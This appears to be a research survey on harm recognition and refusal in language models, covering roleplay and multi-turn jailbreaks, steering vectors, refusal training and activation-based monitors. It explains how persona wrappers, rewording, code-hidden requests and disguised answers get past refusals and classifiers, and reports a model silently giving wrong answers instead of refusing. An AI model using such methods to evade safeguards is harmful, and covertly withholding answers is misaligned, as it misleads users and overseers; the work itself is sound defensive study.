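The account of late recognition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, is based on a single prompt. Changing one word of the disguise made the model highly likely to refuse right after it restated the request. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as proof that such mechanisms exist. It is unknown how often a model writes a dangerous word without first representing it.

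The tendency to stay consistent with an answer already begun has broader support, because several groups have found it in Llama and Gemma models. In most of those experiments, however, the researchers supplied the harmful text, whereas Haiku wrote its own. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence for shallow safety training holds in selected models and settings and does not establish a universal rule.

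Howard and colleagues' results also count against an extreme version of the idea, because Qwen2.5-7B's refusals evidently did not depend on one fixed opening. They made the model choose its words much more randomly than usual. In 43% of its answers to prompts it normally refuses, it left its usual opening within four tokens, and about half of those answers no longer matched any known refusal phrase. Yet on the same benchmark, the model still refused about 93% of the prompts it normally refuses. Some of the unmatched answers may also have been refusals in unfamiliar words.

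A required answer format can hold back a refusal even when the model has no sentence to finish. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. When the models had to reply with a single letter, they committed to the correct one in their middle layers, whether or not they tended to refuse the same question in open-ended form.

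Models that reason before they answer can write out a hidden word and respond to it before the user sees anything. *ShallowDefend* (2026) adds a similar step by training a model to assess the request and record a decision before it replies. This training mostly changes the assessment and the decision, and has little effect on the answer that follows. But models can also stay consistent with what they have already written while they are still reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* suggests this by showing that the first sentence of the reasoning influences what follows.

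## How does the wording around a request weaken or strengthen refusal?

A model that refuses a plain harmful request will often answer it, with the wording unchanged, when the prompt also gives the model a role to play. Either the surrounding text weakens the model's internal signal of harm, or the signal survives but no longer leads to a refusal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tried to determine which happens by putting harmful and harmless requests into the same roleplays.

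### Matched requests in the same roleplay

The researchers took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another public set, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each by hand. Each counterpart kept the topic, grammatical form and kind of output requested, but not the harmful aim. For example, a request to secretly read a partner's messages might become a request to read one's own messages on a second phone. The researchers then placed both versions in four roleplays, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research.

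Four open-weight chat models from three families (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B) refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Inside the roleplays, their average refusal rate was between 0% and 10.4%. Qwen3 refused 99.4% of the plain AdvBench requests and none of them in any roleplay. Letting it reason before answering the roleplay requests reduced the share of harmful answers only from 97.4% to 91.6%.

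Gemma's 41.0% refusal rate on HarmBench is probably too low, because it came from a search for stock phrases. In a later run on half of those requests, a language model judged the answers and counted 67.4% as refusals.

### How much of the harm signal survives

For each model, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the activations on harmful requests and subtracted the average on their harmless counterparts. They did this once for plain requests and once for requests inside a roleplay. Anything the roleplay adds equally to the harmful and harmless requests cancels out.

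The projection score measures how much of the plain contrast, p, remains in the wrapped contrast, w:

score = (w · p) / (p · p)

The denominator is the squared length of p. A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as the plain one along the same direction, and 0 means nothing remains along that direction.

Suppose the plain contrast is (3, 4), with a squared length of 25. If the wrapped contrast at the request is (2.7, 3.6), the score is (2.7 × 3 + 3.6 × 4) / 25 = 22.5 / 25 = 0.9. If the wrapped contrast at the assistant-start tokens is (0.6, 0.8), the score there is (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) / 25 = 5 / 25 = 0.2. In this example, nearly all of the contrast survives at the request, but only a fifth remains where the answer begins. (The real calculation uses a separate plain contrast for each position.)

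The table gives the real scores on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. It covers only requests that the model refused when asked plainly, split by whether it still refused them in the roleplay.

| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the answer's start, refusal lost | At the answer's start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
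| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | No such requests |

The results on HarmBench were similar. When the model no longer refused, the scores were 0.79 to 0.88 at the request and 0.09 to 0.25 at the start of the answer. When it still refused, the scores at the start of the answer were 0.35 to 0.40.

The contrast only became shorter in the invented example, but in the real models it also changed direction. For Llama on AdvBench, the contrast at the start of the answer shrank to 29% of its plain length and had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to the plain contrast. At the request, it kept 99% of its length and had a cosine similarity of 0.81.

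These results fit the separation between harm and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues reported, but the scores at the request partly reflect the models' architecture. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so the activations on the request can't be changed by later instructions or by an attacker supplying the opening words of the answer. Kwon found that a probe still gave harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98 for requests that this second attack had turned from refusals into compliance. Only the text before the request, such as a role description, could have weakened the contrast at the request.

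The scores at the start of the answer fell to about 0.3 even when the model kept refusing, so most of the drop comes with the roleplay whether or not it succeeds. The difference in scores between lost and kept refusals is smaller than this drop, but it remained when the researchers excluded roleplays with few kept refusals and used one common reference for both groups. A low score doesn't mean the information about harm is gone, because a trained probe might still find it in a contrast that has shrunk or changed direction.

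### Why the parts work better together

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each roleplay into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both benchmarks and all four roleplays.

| Text around the harmful request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
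| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

When each of the three parts is added alone, the increases in the rate of harmful answers sum to about 22 points, but adding all three together raises the rate by 66 points. Testing one suspicious phrase at a time would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a full roleplay.

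In the earlier comparison, the plain prompts for Llama and Qwen included a standard system message that the roleplays lacked, which could have accounted for some of the lost refusals. This experiment used the same system message in all eight combinations, and refusals still collapsed.

In Llama, much of the scenario's effect passed through a few attention heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads in one layer with those from the same prompt without the scenario, harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. Putting the three heads' scenario outputs into a prompt without a scenario raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so these heads are only part of the mechanism. The researchers also tested whether the heads distinguish acting out an activity from analysing it, but the results changed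 with the exact wording of the instructions.

### Restoring the refusal

If the weaker contrast at the answer's start helps cause compliance, adding the missing part back should restore the refusal. In the invented example, the missing part is (3, 4) − (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by adding the real equivalent to the assistant-start tokens of harmful roleplay prompts, one layer at a time and at several strengths.

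With the repair at its best settings, Llama refused 100% of the requests in every roleplay on both benchmarks. Qwen2.5 refused between 71% and 100%, and Gemma between 76% and 100%. Results for Qwen3 varied far more. On AdvBench, the repair raised its refusals by 100 percentage points in the historical roleplay but by only 0.2 in the military one. These figures are best cases, because the researchers built each repair from the same requests they tested it on and then picked the strongest result.

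A related edit had a fairer test. The researchers used one group of requests to measure how adding the scenario shifts the activations at the start of the answer, then reversed that shift on a second group. Harmful answers fell by 54.5 points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3. However, most of the second group had appeared in earlier stages of the project, so the test was not fully independent. The edit also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. It seems to make the model more likely to refuse in general, which would make it a poor fix for a deployed system.

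In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) changed the model's persona without changing the prompt. They extracted a direction for a compliant persona and added it to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 20. The refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although 56% of the answers were incoherent or otherwise degraded. Also adding a refusal direction at layer 14 raised the rate only to 2.6%, while adding one at layers 22 and 24 raised it to 65.5%. This suggests that the persona interferes with refusal late, after the model has computed a refusal signal.

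The researchers' main evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, but they had just added it at that same layer, so removing it largely undid their own intervention. Removing it at layer 22 is more informative. Refusals returned to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%.

### A stated purpose that leads to wrong answers

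Context can also make a model withhold an answer that it would normally give. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When a sentence before the question indicated that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. The model never openly refused, but gave wrong answers instead.

Guessing would give 50%, so the model was not consistently choosing the wrong option, as it would if it were planning to mislead. It still had the information, since a feature for "correct answer" was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases.

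The researchers traced the errors to attention. An attention head compares a query computed at the current token with a key computed at each earlier token. The better the match, the more information the head copies from that earlier token. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, some heads copy the right letter because "correct answer" features in the key match "need an answer" features in the query.

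When the prompt included a harmful purpose, a refusal feature in the query interacted with harm-detection features in the key, which reduced the match between query and key. The effect of this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The two options then received similar amounts of attention, and the wrong one often received slightly more. The refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features.

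The researchers call this feature "refuse and redirect" because in other text it is active when an assistant detects harm and offers a safer alternative. Suppressing it restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably help, but strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the harm signal may be spread over many layers, while one feature in one layer is enough to control whether the model withholds the answer.

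The base model scored 100% even with the harmful purpose stated, so the behaviour appeared only after further training. It is unknown whether that training created the mechanism or put an existing one to a new use. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but it shows that counting refusals can miss withholding altogether, because a user with a harmful aim gets a wrong answer and no warning. An innocent user whose purpose sounds harmful would get the same.

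### Whether jailbreaks weaken recognition itself

In the roleplay experiments, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests mostly remained when measured at the request. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, however, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) report that many jailbreaks reduce the harm signal. They collected 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, excluding multi-turn attacks. For each effective type, they calculated a jailbreak vector, which is the average change in activations at the last token of the instruction when the jailbreak is added.

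The vectors for different types of jailbreak were similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Subtracting the vector for one type also stopped other types. In the four models most vulnerable to jailbreaks, this cut the success rate of previously successful attacks from 100% to below 5% on average, while subtracting a random vector cut it only to between 57% and 71%.

Most of the jailbreak vectors pointed away from the harmfulness direction, and jailbroken requests scored lower along that direction than plain ones in most models. The size of this drop did not correlate with how often a jailbreak succeeded. Ball and colleagues then removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors and repeated the test. In most models, the vectors became much less effective at stopping attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.3% to 48.0% in Vicuna 13B, but only from 4.5%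 to 6.6% in MPT 7B. They conclude that weakening the harm signal is a central mechanism but not the only one.

Two features of this design leave room for doubt. First, the researchers compared jailbroken requests with plain harmful ones, not with harmless requests in the same wrapping. In the worked example at the start, harmful requests scored 6.4 on average, harmless ones 1.4, and the threshold was 3.9. If a jailbreak lowered every score by 3, harmful requests would average 3.4 and seem harmless, although they would still score 5 points more than harmless requests in the same wrapping. Second, adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse even harmless questions. Subtracting a vector that points away from harm has the same effect, so it could restore refusal even if the jailbreak had not worked by weakening recognition.

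He, Wang and colleagues tested seven jailbreak methods on five models in *JailbreakScope*. They trained probes to separate harmful from safe prompts and found that jailbreaks moved harmful prompts towards the safe side. The shift correlated with changes in the components that promote refusal or agreement. But a probe trained without jailbreaks may misjudge prompts because of unusual wording that has little to do with harm.

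*HARC* could reconcile these results, because it found different patterns for different attacks. The table shows how successful jailbreaks affected the two signals in Llama-3.1-8B before the model began to answer.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Stayed active | Suppressed |
| Automated rewriting of the request | Suppressed | Stayed active |
| Request hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

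The persona result agrees with the roleplay study. Rewriting changes the request itself, so it can weaken recognition more directly, and Mishra and colleagues also found a weaker harm signal on reworded requests. Oddly, rewritten requests succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, which is a reason not to treat any single direction as the whole of a refusal. Once the model was writing its answer, both signals returned strongly for the first two kinds of attack but only weakly for the third.

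Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that different jailbreaks exploit different features. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether each attempt would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time in all five models, and more than 80% in three, on methods they had been trained on, but they often did worse than guessing on new ones.

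The probes may have transferred poorly only because they learned the quirks of particular attacks. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes could have missed a shared feature. Ball and colleagues' results suggest that one exists, since a vector from one jailbreak would stop the others only if they had something in common. Jailbreaks could easily share a component that affects refusal and still differ in the details that determine whether a particular attempt works.

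Kirch and colleagues also compared linear probes with small neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns. They used each to steer the models on 100 plain harmful requests. Without steering, the models complied with 21% on average. Steering towards compliance raised this to 28% with the linear probe and 41% with the network, while steering towards refusal lowered it to 15% and 5%, respectively. The researchers infer that models encode the relevant features non-linearly. However, some of the network's advantage may come from its more flexible steering procedure, which adjusted each activation repeatedly, whereas the linear method added the same vector everywhere.

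Roleplay seems mainly to make a model less likely to refuse requests it still recognizes as harmful, while rewriting a request or hiding it in code can also weaken the recognition itself. The evidence for weakened recognition would be stronger if more studies applied the same jailbreaks to harmless requests.

### Training the link

If a model often registers harm without refusing, training could try to make the two signals appear together. The method in *HARC* measures each signal as the cosine similarity between an activation and the relevant direction. On a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

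L = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

where h is the harm signal at the end of the request, r is the refusal signal at the template token after it, and m is the level that both should reach. Suppose m is 0.5. A persona jailbreak with h = 0.6 and r = 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any positive value of either signal. A matching penalty covers the first 32 tokens of the answer, because some attacks hide the harm until the model has started writing. The training also includes ordinary examples of refusals and a term that keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

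The researchers tested four kinds of jailbreak and used XSTest to count refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Circuit Breakers and RepBend are earlier methods that also alter a model's activations during training.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: successful attacks | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless questions refused | Qwen-2.5-7B: successful attacks | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
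| None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples only | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

RepBend stopped more attacks, but only by refusing almost everything. HARC hardly changed average scores on five tests of general ability, which went from 0.668 to 0.670 in Llama and from 0.714 to 0.717 in Qwen.

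The second row is the most useful comparison because that model was trained on the same data without the added penalties. Training on refusal examples alone produced most of the drop in successful attacks, but it also made the model refuse far more harmless questions. The clearest benefit of the penalties is therefore that they help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Versions that applied the penalties only to the prompt or only to the answer resisted attacks about as well as the full method, but refused more harmless questions.

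In Llama-3.1-70B, HARC cut the success rate of three of the four attacks to below 1%. The fourth, which hides requests in code, still succeeded 24.2% of the time, down from 68.8%. In the 8B version, its success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The researchers attribute the difficulty of stopping this attack to the faint harm signal on such prompts, which gives the training little to strengthen.

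The tests did not include attackers who know about the method and design prompts to evade it. Someone with access to the model's weights could also use about 160 harmful examples to undo the training.

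## What happens to harm recognition over a long conversation?

The roleplay jailbreaks came in a single message, so the whole request was in front of the model before it answered. In a conversation, the harm can arrive in pieces. Suppose a user sends four messages:

| Turn | What the user asks about | What appears for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How banks check who is calling | Nothing harmful |
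| 2 | How phone fraud against older people works | A harmful topic |
| 3 | Which of these tricks an aunt who lives alone would believe | A harmful direction |
| 4 | A script for a call to get the aunt's account code | A harmful request |

A worried nephew could easily send the second message, and perhaps the third. If the model refuses at turn 4, the lag is two turns, one turn or zero, depending on whether the harm is taken to start at turn 2, 3 or 4. The harm features active at turn 2 may also be responding only to the topic of fraud, much as some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to "bomb" in almost any context.

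Later messages can't erase whatever signal the model produces at turn 2, but it is uncertain how much of that signal reaches the tokens where the model forms its later answers.

### The same reply with more history

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied Crescendo, a jailbreak that approaches a harmful request gradually. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it trained with circuit breakers. In earlier tests, circuit breakers had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%. But automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the protected model, compared with 64.2% against the original.

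The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, to classify each token of a reply as belonging to a harmful or a harmless exchange. They trained it on single requests with single replies, and it classified new examples of that kind with at least 99.7% accuracy. For five successful Crescendo conversations, they then kept the final harmful reply identical and varied how many of the preceding turns were in the model's context.

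As the visible history grew, the probe tended to classify fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The largest drop came with the first added turn in four of the five conversations. With the full conversation visible, the activations on the harmful reply were closer to those for harmless exchanges. Replacing the history with a plain statement of the harmful request consistently raised the share of tokens classified as harmful.

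The model's own earlier replies contributed to the effect in some conversations, where hiding them from the model raised the share of harmful tokens. In other conversations, hiding them barely changed that share. Putting the whole history into one user message made almost no difference, so the content mattered more than the division into turns.

The probe found a weak harm signal while the model wrote the harmful reply, even though every earlier hint was in view. The signal should have been strong if the model had recognized the harm and merely failed to refuse, as the evidence on single requests might suggest. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each prompt contains too little explicit harm to move the activations out of the range for harmless exchanges, so nothing triggers a refusal. If they are right, the model doesn't recognize the harm, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't when it wrote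 out the hidden word.

Five conversations are a small sample, and the probe's training data included no long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have responded to something other than harmfulness. They also added conversation history to a fixed reply and did not track one signal from turn to turn, so their results don't show that an early signal fades.

### Readings from the user's messages

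Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found nearly the reverse in readings at the last token of the user's message. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing three automated multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, with harmless conversations on matching topics. A harmfulness direction separated the attacks from the harmless conversations only weakly in early turns and much better in middle and late ones. Separation was best when the model had the whole conversation and generally worse when it had only the latest message, so the signal depended partly on earlier turns.

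They conclude that these attacks do not work by suppressing the harm signal. As a stand-in for refusal, they used the direction that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, and found that it was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. This extends the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues reported for single requests.

The two studies measured the harm signal at different tokens, and a model could have a clear signal on a request but a weak one on its own reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used a probe trained on single exchanges, whereas the best direction in the later study came from whole conversations. A long conversation may shift the harm signal into a form that a single-exchange probe cannot detect.

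However, the rise over turns was strongest for the direction that Husieva and Alvarez calculated from final turns, which one would expect to fit final turns best. They also suggest that later messages may simply be more explicit, which could contribute to the rise. Their analysis is correlational, and the weak separation in early turns is little evidence that the model recognised the harm from the beginning.

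Added conversation history can also weaken a model's internal harm signal. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's parameters would have to change to make it begin its answer with "Sure". Harmful requests tend to produce similar changes, so a request can be scored for harm by how closely its change matches theirs. They compared 537 jailbreak conversations written by people with 2,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection.

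In Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each user message separately and keeping the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.81. Scoring all the user's messages together lowered it to 0.74, which the researchers attribute to harmless text diluting the signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, scoring the messages together worked better, but the best AUROC was only 0.59. For successful Crescendo attacks on Llama, the AUROC was 0.50 for separate messages and about 0.3 for longer stretches, which means that over longer stretches the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary chats. The method doesn't score the model's replies, where the harmful content of such attacks mostly appears. A threshold chosen on artificial chats also flagged more than 90% of real ones.

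Models mostly still recognize a plainly worded harmful request after a short harmless exchange. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), a refusal-related score crossed its threshold on 93.0% of harmful requests alone, and on 89.5% when one harmless question and answer came first. But a signal can fade even within one message. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined jailbreaks that a probe had missed at the final token of the prompt. In 279 of them, across three models, the researchers could locate the original harmful request inside the prompt, and the same probe detected all 279 when applied at that request.

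Models' answers don't show a simple decline in safety either. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models on users who said they planned to treat themselves. The share of answers containing unsafe medical guidance rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe answers fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by the eleventh turn. More of the user's messages were safe later in those conversations, but the answers did not become correspondingly safer, so the latest message alone can't explain the decline. Neither paper measured whether the models' internal harm signal had faded or had stopped leading to refusals.

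### When a conversation becomes harmful

To measure how early a model recognises harm, someone first has to decide when the harm began. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason in writing about the whole conversation and rate it on a five-level scale before each answer. The last column applies the scale to the invented conversation.

| Level | State of the conversation | Response | Invented conversation |
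|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Answer fully | Turn 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive but harmless | Answer fully | Turn 2 |
| 3 | Heading towards harm | Answer with limits | Turn 3 |
| 4 | Disguised harmful request | Decline | None |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Decline | Turn 4 |

A conversation reaches level 3 when the turns together reveal a harmful direction that no single turn would. It reaches level 4 when a natural, helpful answer to the latest message would have to contain harmful material. The third message in the invented conversation could reasonably be rated 2 or 3, depending on whether the reader pictures a nephew who wants to warn his aunt or rob her. It could also be rated 4 if a helpful answer would advise him on deceiving her.

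Two trained annotators rated 200 conversations, each cut off at a particular turn. Their agreement on the harm level was 0.90, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the training data, was 0.86 and 0.84. But this measure penalises a one-level disagreement only lightly, and 75 of the 200 conversations were harmless. A one-level disagreement can move the start of the harm by a whole turn. Between levels 3 and 4, it also changes the right response from a limited answer to a refusal. The annotators' agreement with Claude on the right response was lower, at 0.82 and 0.81.

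Raters can therefore agree closely on the scale as a whole and still disagree about the exact turn at which harm began. Locating that turn is also difficult for probes on deployed models, because they have to score openings that are still harmless.

The trained model declined more often as attacks progressed. It answered fully at 97% of first turns and declined at 76% of seventh turns. It noted signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, but in almost none of the harmless conversations. These figures show that a model can learn to track a harmful direction in writing. Miah and colleagues worked only with text, so they did not test whether an untrained model's activations already contain this information.

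### Detecting harm and predicting it

A monitor detects harm if its score reflects something already in the conversation. It predicts harm if, before anything harmful has appeared, its score distinguishes conversations that will turn harmful from those that won't. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) builds this distinction into its labels for AI agents that work by typing commands. It trains one kind of probe to recognise a harmful step and a "lookahead" probe to recognise the step just before one. Even the lookahead probe could be detecting harm rather than predicting it if the agent has already written down its plan by then.

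*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor meant to predict harm while a model is writing its reply. It may use only activations that the model has already computed, with no extra run of the model and no repeated calls to a second one. At each token it combines three scores:

g = f − αc + βr

The first score, f, estimates whether harmful text will start within the next 16 tokens. The second, c, measures signs that the reply is supportive or cautious, and a higher value makes an alarm less likely. The third, r, measures how far the activations have moved from their values on the prompt, along a direction that separates unsafe from safe replies to the same prompt. The weights α and β are fixed in advance.

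To avoid reacting to a single odd token, the monitor uses a running average, m, equal to 30% of the new score plus 70% of the previous average. If m starts at 0 and the scores are 1, 3 and 3, m rises to 0.30, 1.11 and 1.68. With a threshold of 1.4, the alarm would sound at the third token.

The researchers tested the monitor, AERIC, on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B against three separate safety models. Two of these, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, normally judge finished text, while Qwen3Guard-Stream checks text as it appears. On DiaSafety, a set of dialogues in which harm depends on context, AERIC had an AUROC of 0.714 with Qwen and 0.718 with Gemma, compared with 0.686 for the best of the other three. On a set of harmful advice, its best result was 0.858, against 0.822. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage is modest. The difference in speed is much clearer, with AERIC slowing generation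 by 2.3% and Qwen3Guard-Stream by 79.4%.

These AUROCs use the running average at the end of the reply, when any harmful text has already appeared, so they measure detection. With Qwen, the forecasting score f alone reached an AUROC of only 0.687 on harmful advice. Adding c, the evidence of a cautious or supportive reply, raised this to 0.843.

A second test measured how soon the internal harm signal appeared when requests were openly harmful. The system prompt told the models to answer directly, without refusals or disclaimers.

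| Requests and model | AERIC alarm within 8 tokens | AERIC alarm within 64 tokens | Best other monitor within 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen | 57.5% | 64.4% | 21.9% |
| HarmBench, Gemma | 34.4% | 46.6% | 37.5% |
| SocialHarmBench, Qwen | 63.5% | 68.5% | 20.4% |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma | 67.6% | 73.6% | 33.2% |

Most of AERIC's alarms came within eight tokens, before the reply could contain much harmful detail. That is early enough to be useful, but the requests were openly harmful, so the alarms may reflect harm in the prompt. Testing whether AERIC can predict a harmful reply would require prompts that could lead to either a harmful or a harmless one.

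The comparison with the other monitors is also uneven. AERIC's threshold was tuned to allow alarms on up to 10% of safe replies in a separate calibration set, while the others kept their standard settings. One interruption in every ten safe replies would be far too many for a public chatbot. When the limit was halved to 5%, Qwen's monitor caught 76.6% of harmful calibration replies within 16 tokens, down from 89.8%. The second test contained only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate for new conversations.

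AERIC looks at most 16 tokens ahead, about a sentence. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) used the path of the conversation to look for a warning several turns ahead. It converted each message into a point, using either word frequencies or a separate language model, and measured features such as the length of the path through the points and the timing of sharp shifts. It therefore used none of the attacked model's activations.

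Across 7,525 Crescendo attacks, these measurements separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.99. Nearly all of that separation was due to the number of turns, because failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 when Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least six, which excluded about seven in eight of the successful attacks. It was 0.61 when they used only the first two turns of the remaining conversations.

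The measurements were taken before the outcome, so they do predict which attacks will succeed, but only weakly. Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the study did not test whether the measurements can distinguish attacks from ordinary conversations, which a monitor would also have to do.

The evidence supports detecting harm that is already in the conversation, sometimes before the model has written much of a harmful reply, but not yet predicting harm from an innocent opening. Because harm is rare, such predictions would also produce many false alarms. Suppose one in a thousand people who ask how phone fraud works goes on to ask for a scam script. A monitor that flagged 70% of those people at the second turn, and only 10% of everyone else, would flag about 143 innocent users for each person it correctly flagged.

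## Can a monitor that reads internal features flag harmful requests sooner?

Monitors can't yet reliably predict which innocent openings will turn harmful, but they can still give early warning in more modest ways. A monitor might flag a request before the model starts its answer, flag an answer before a harmful passage is complete, or raise an alarm before the model refuses. For the question about secretly reading a partner's messages, the alarm would come at the final "out", partway through the instructions, or before "I can't help with that".

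Flagging a harmful request before the model refuses it often gains little. In Howard and colleagues' experiments, only about four in every thousand refusals came after the answer had begun. When the model refuses at the start of its answer, an alarm at the end of the request comes only a few template tokens earlier and prevents nothing. A monitor is useful for requests that the model would answer, or would refuse only after giving part of the answer.

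A monitor that reads only text can also flag a request before the answer begins. Llama Guard 3, for example, is a separate language model trained to classify requests and answers. The main advantage of a probe is that it adds very little computation, because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed, whereas a guard model has to process the whole text again. This makes it practical for a developer to run a probe on every token of every conversation. However, each model needs its own probe, while one guard model can check text from any source.

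### Before the first word

Zhao and colleagues used their harmfulness clusters to build a monitor called Latent Guard. It checks whether the activation at the last token of the request is closer to the harmful cluster or the harmless one. The result is available before the model writes anything.

Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on prompts that had jailbroken a model. On persuasion prompts, which argue for a harmful request instead of disguising it, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. They describe it as generally competitive with Llama Guard 3, and particularly strong on persuasion prompts and wrongly refused harmless requests.

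The persuasion test contained only successful jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often Latent Guard would flag harmless requests worded just as persuasively. Mishra and colleagues found no such advantage over text classifiers on reworded requests, so the large gap may also depend on the kind of rewording and the text classifier used for comparison.

The neuron-based detector in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* also works before the model writes its first word, but it predicts whether the answer will be harmful, so it isn't meant to flag harmful requests that the model will refuse. After training on one dataset, its accuracy averaged 79.4% on other benchmarks. That is about one error in five, which is too many for a monitor that blocks answers on its own.

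### A probe for every token

A signal at the end of the request doesn't help if the harm appears only in the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that keeps checking while Claude writes, to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's previous system, Constitutional Classifiers, used only text classifiers, trained on examples that Anthropic produced from a written set of rules called a constitution. One classifier read the request and another read only the answer, and attackers exploited this separation. Some scattered a harmful question across several functions in a block of code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless when read without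 the request.

Disguising a request also makes the model's answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two suggests that a cleverer disguise would reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads each stretch of the answer together with the request. This classifier was harder to bypass but needed about 50% more computation, so Anthropic looked for a method that needed less computation to run on all traffic. Anthropic had built classifiers from sparse autoencoder features in 2024, but the new system uses a linear probe that reads the activations directly.

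At each token t, the probe computes

z = w · a + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where a joins the token's activations from every layer into one long list, w holds a weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. The second line turns the score z into a probability of harm, p, so that a score of zero becomes 50%. Using all the layers worked best. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attempts to break the system, around 1.4% of attacks then got past the probe, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

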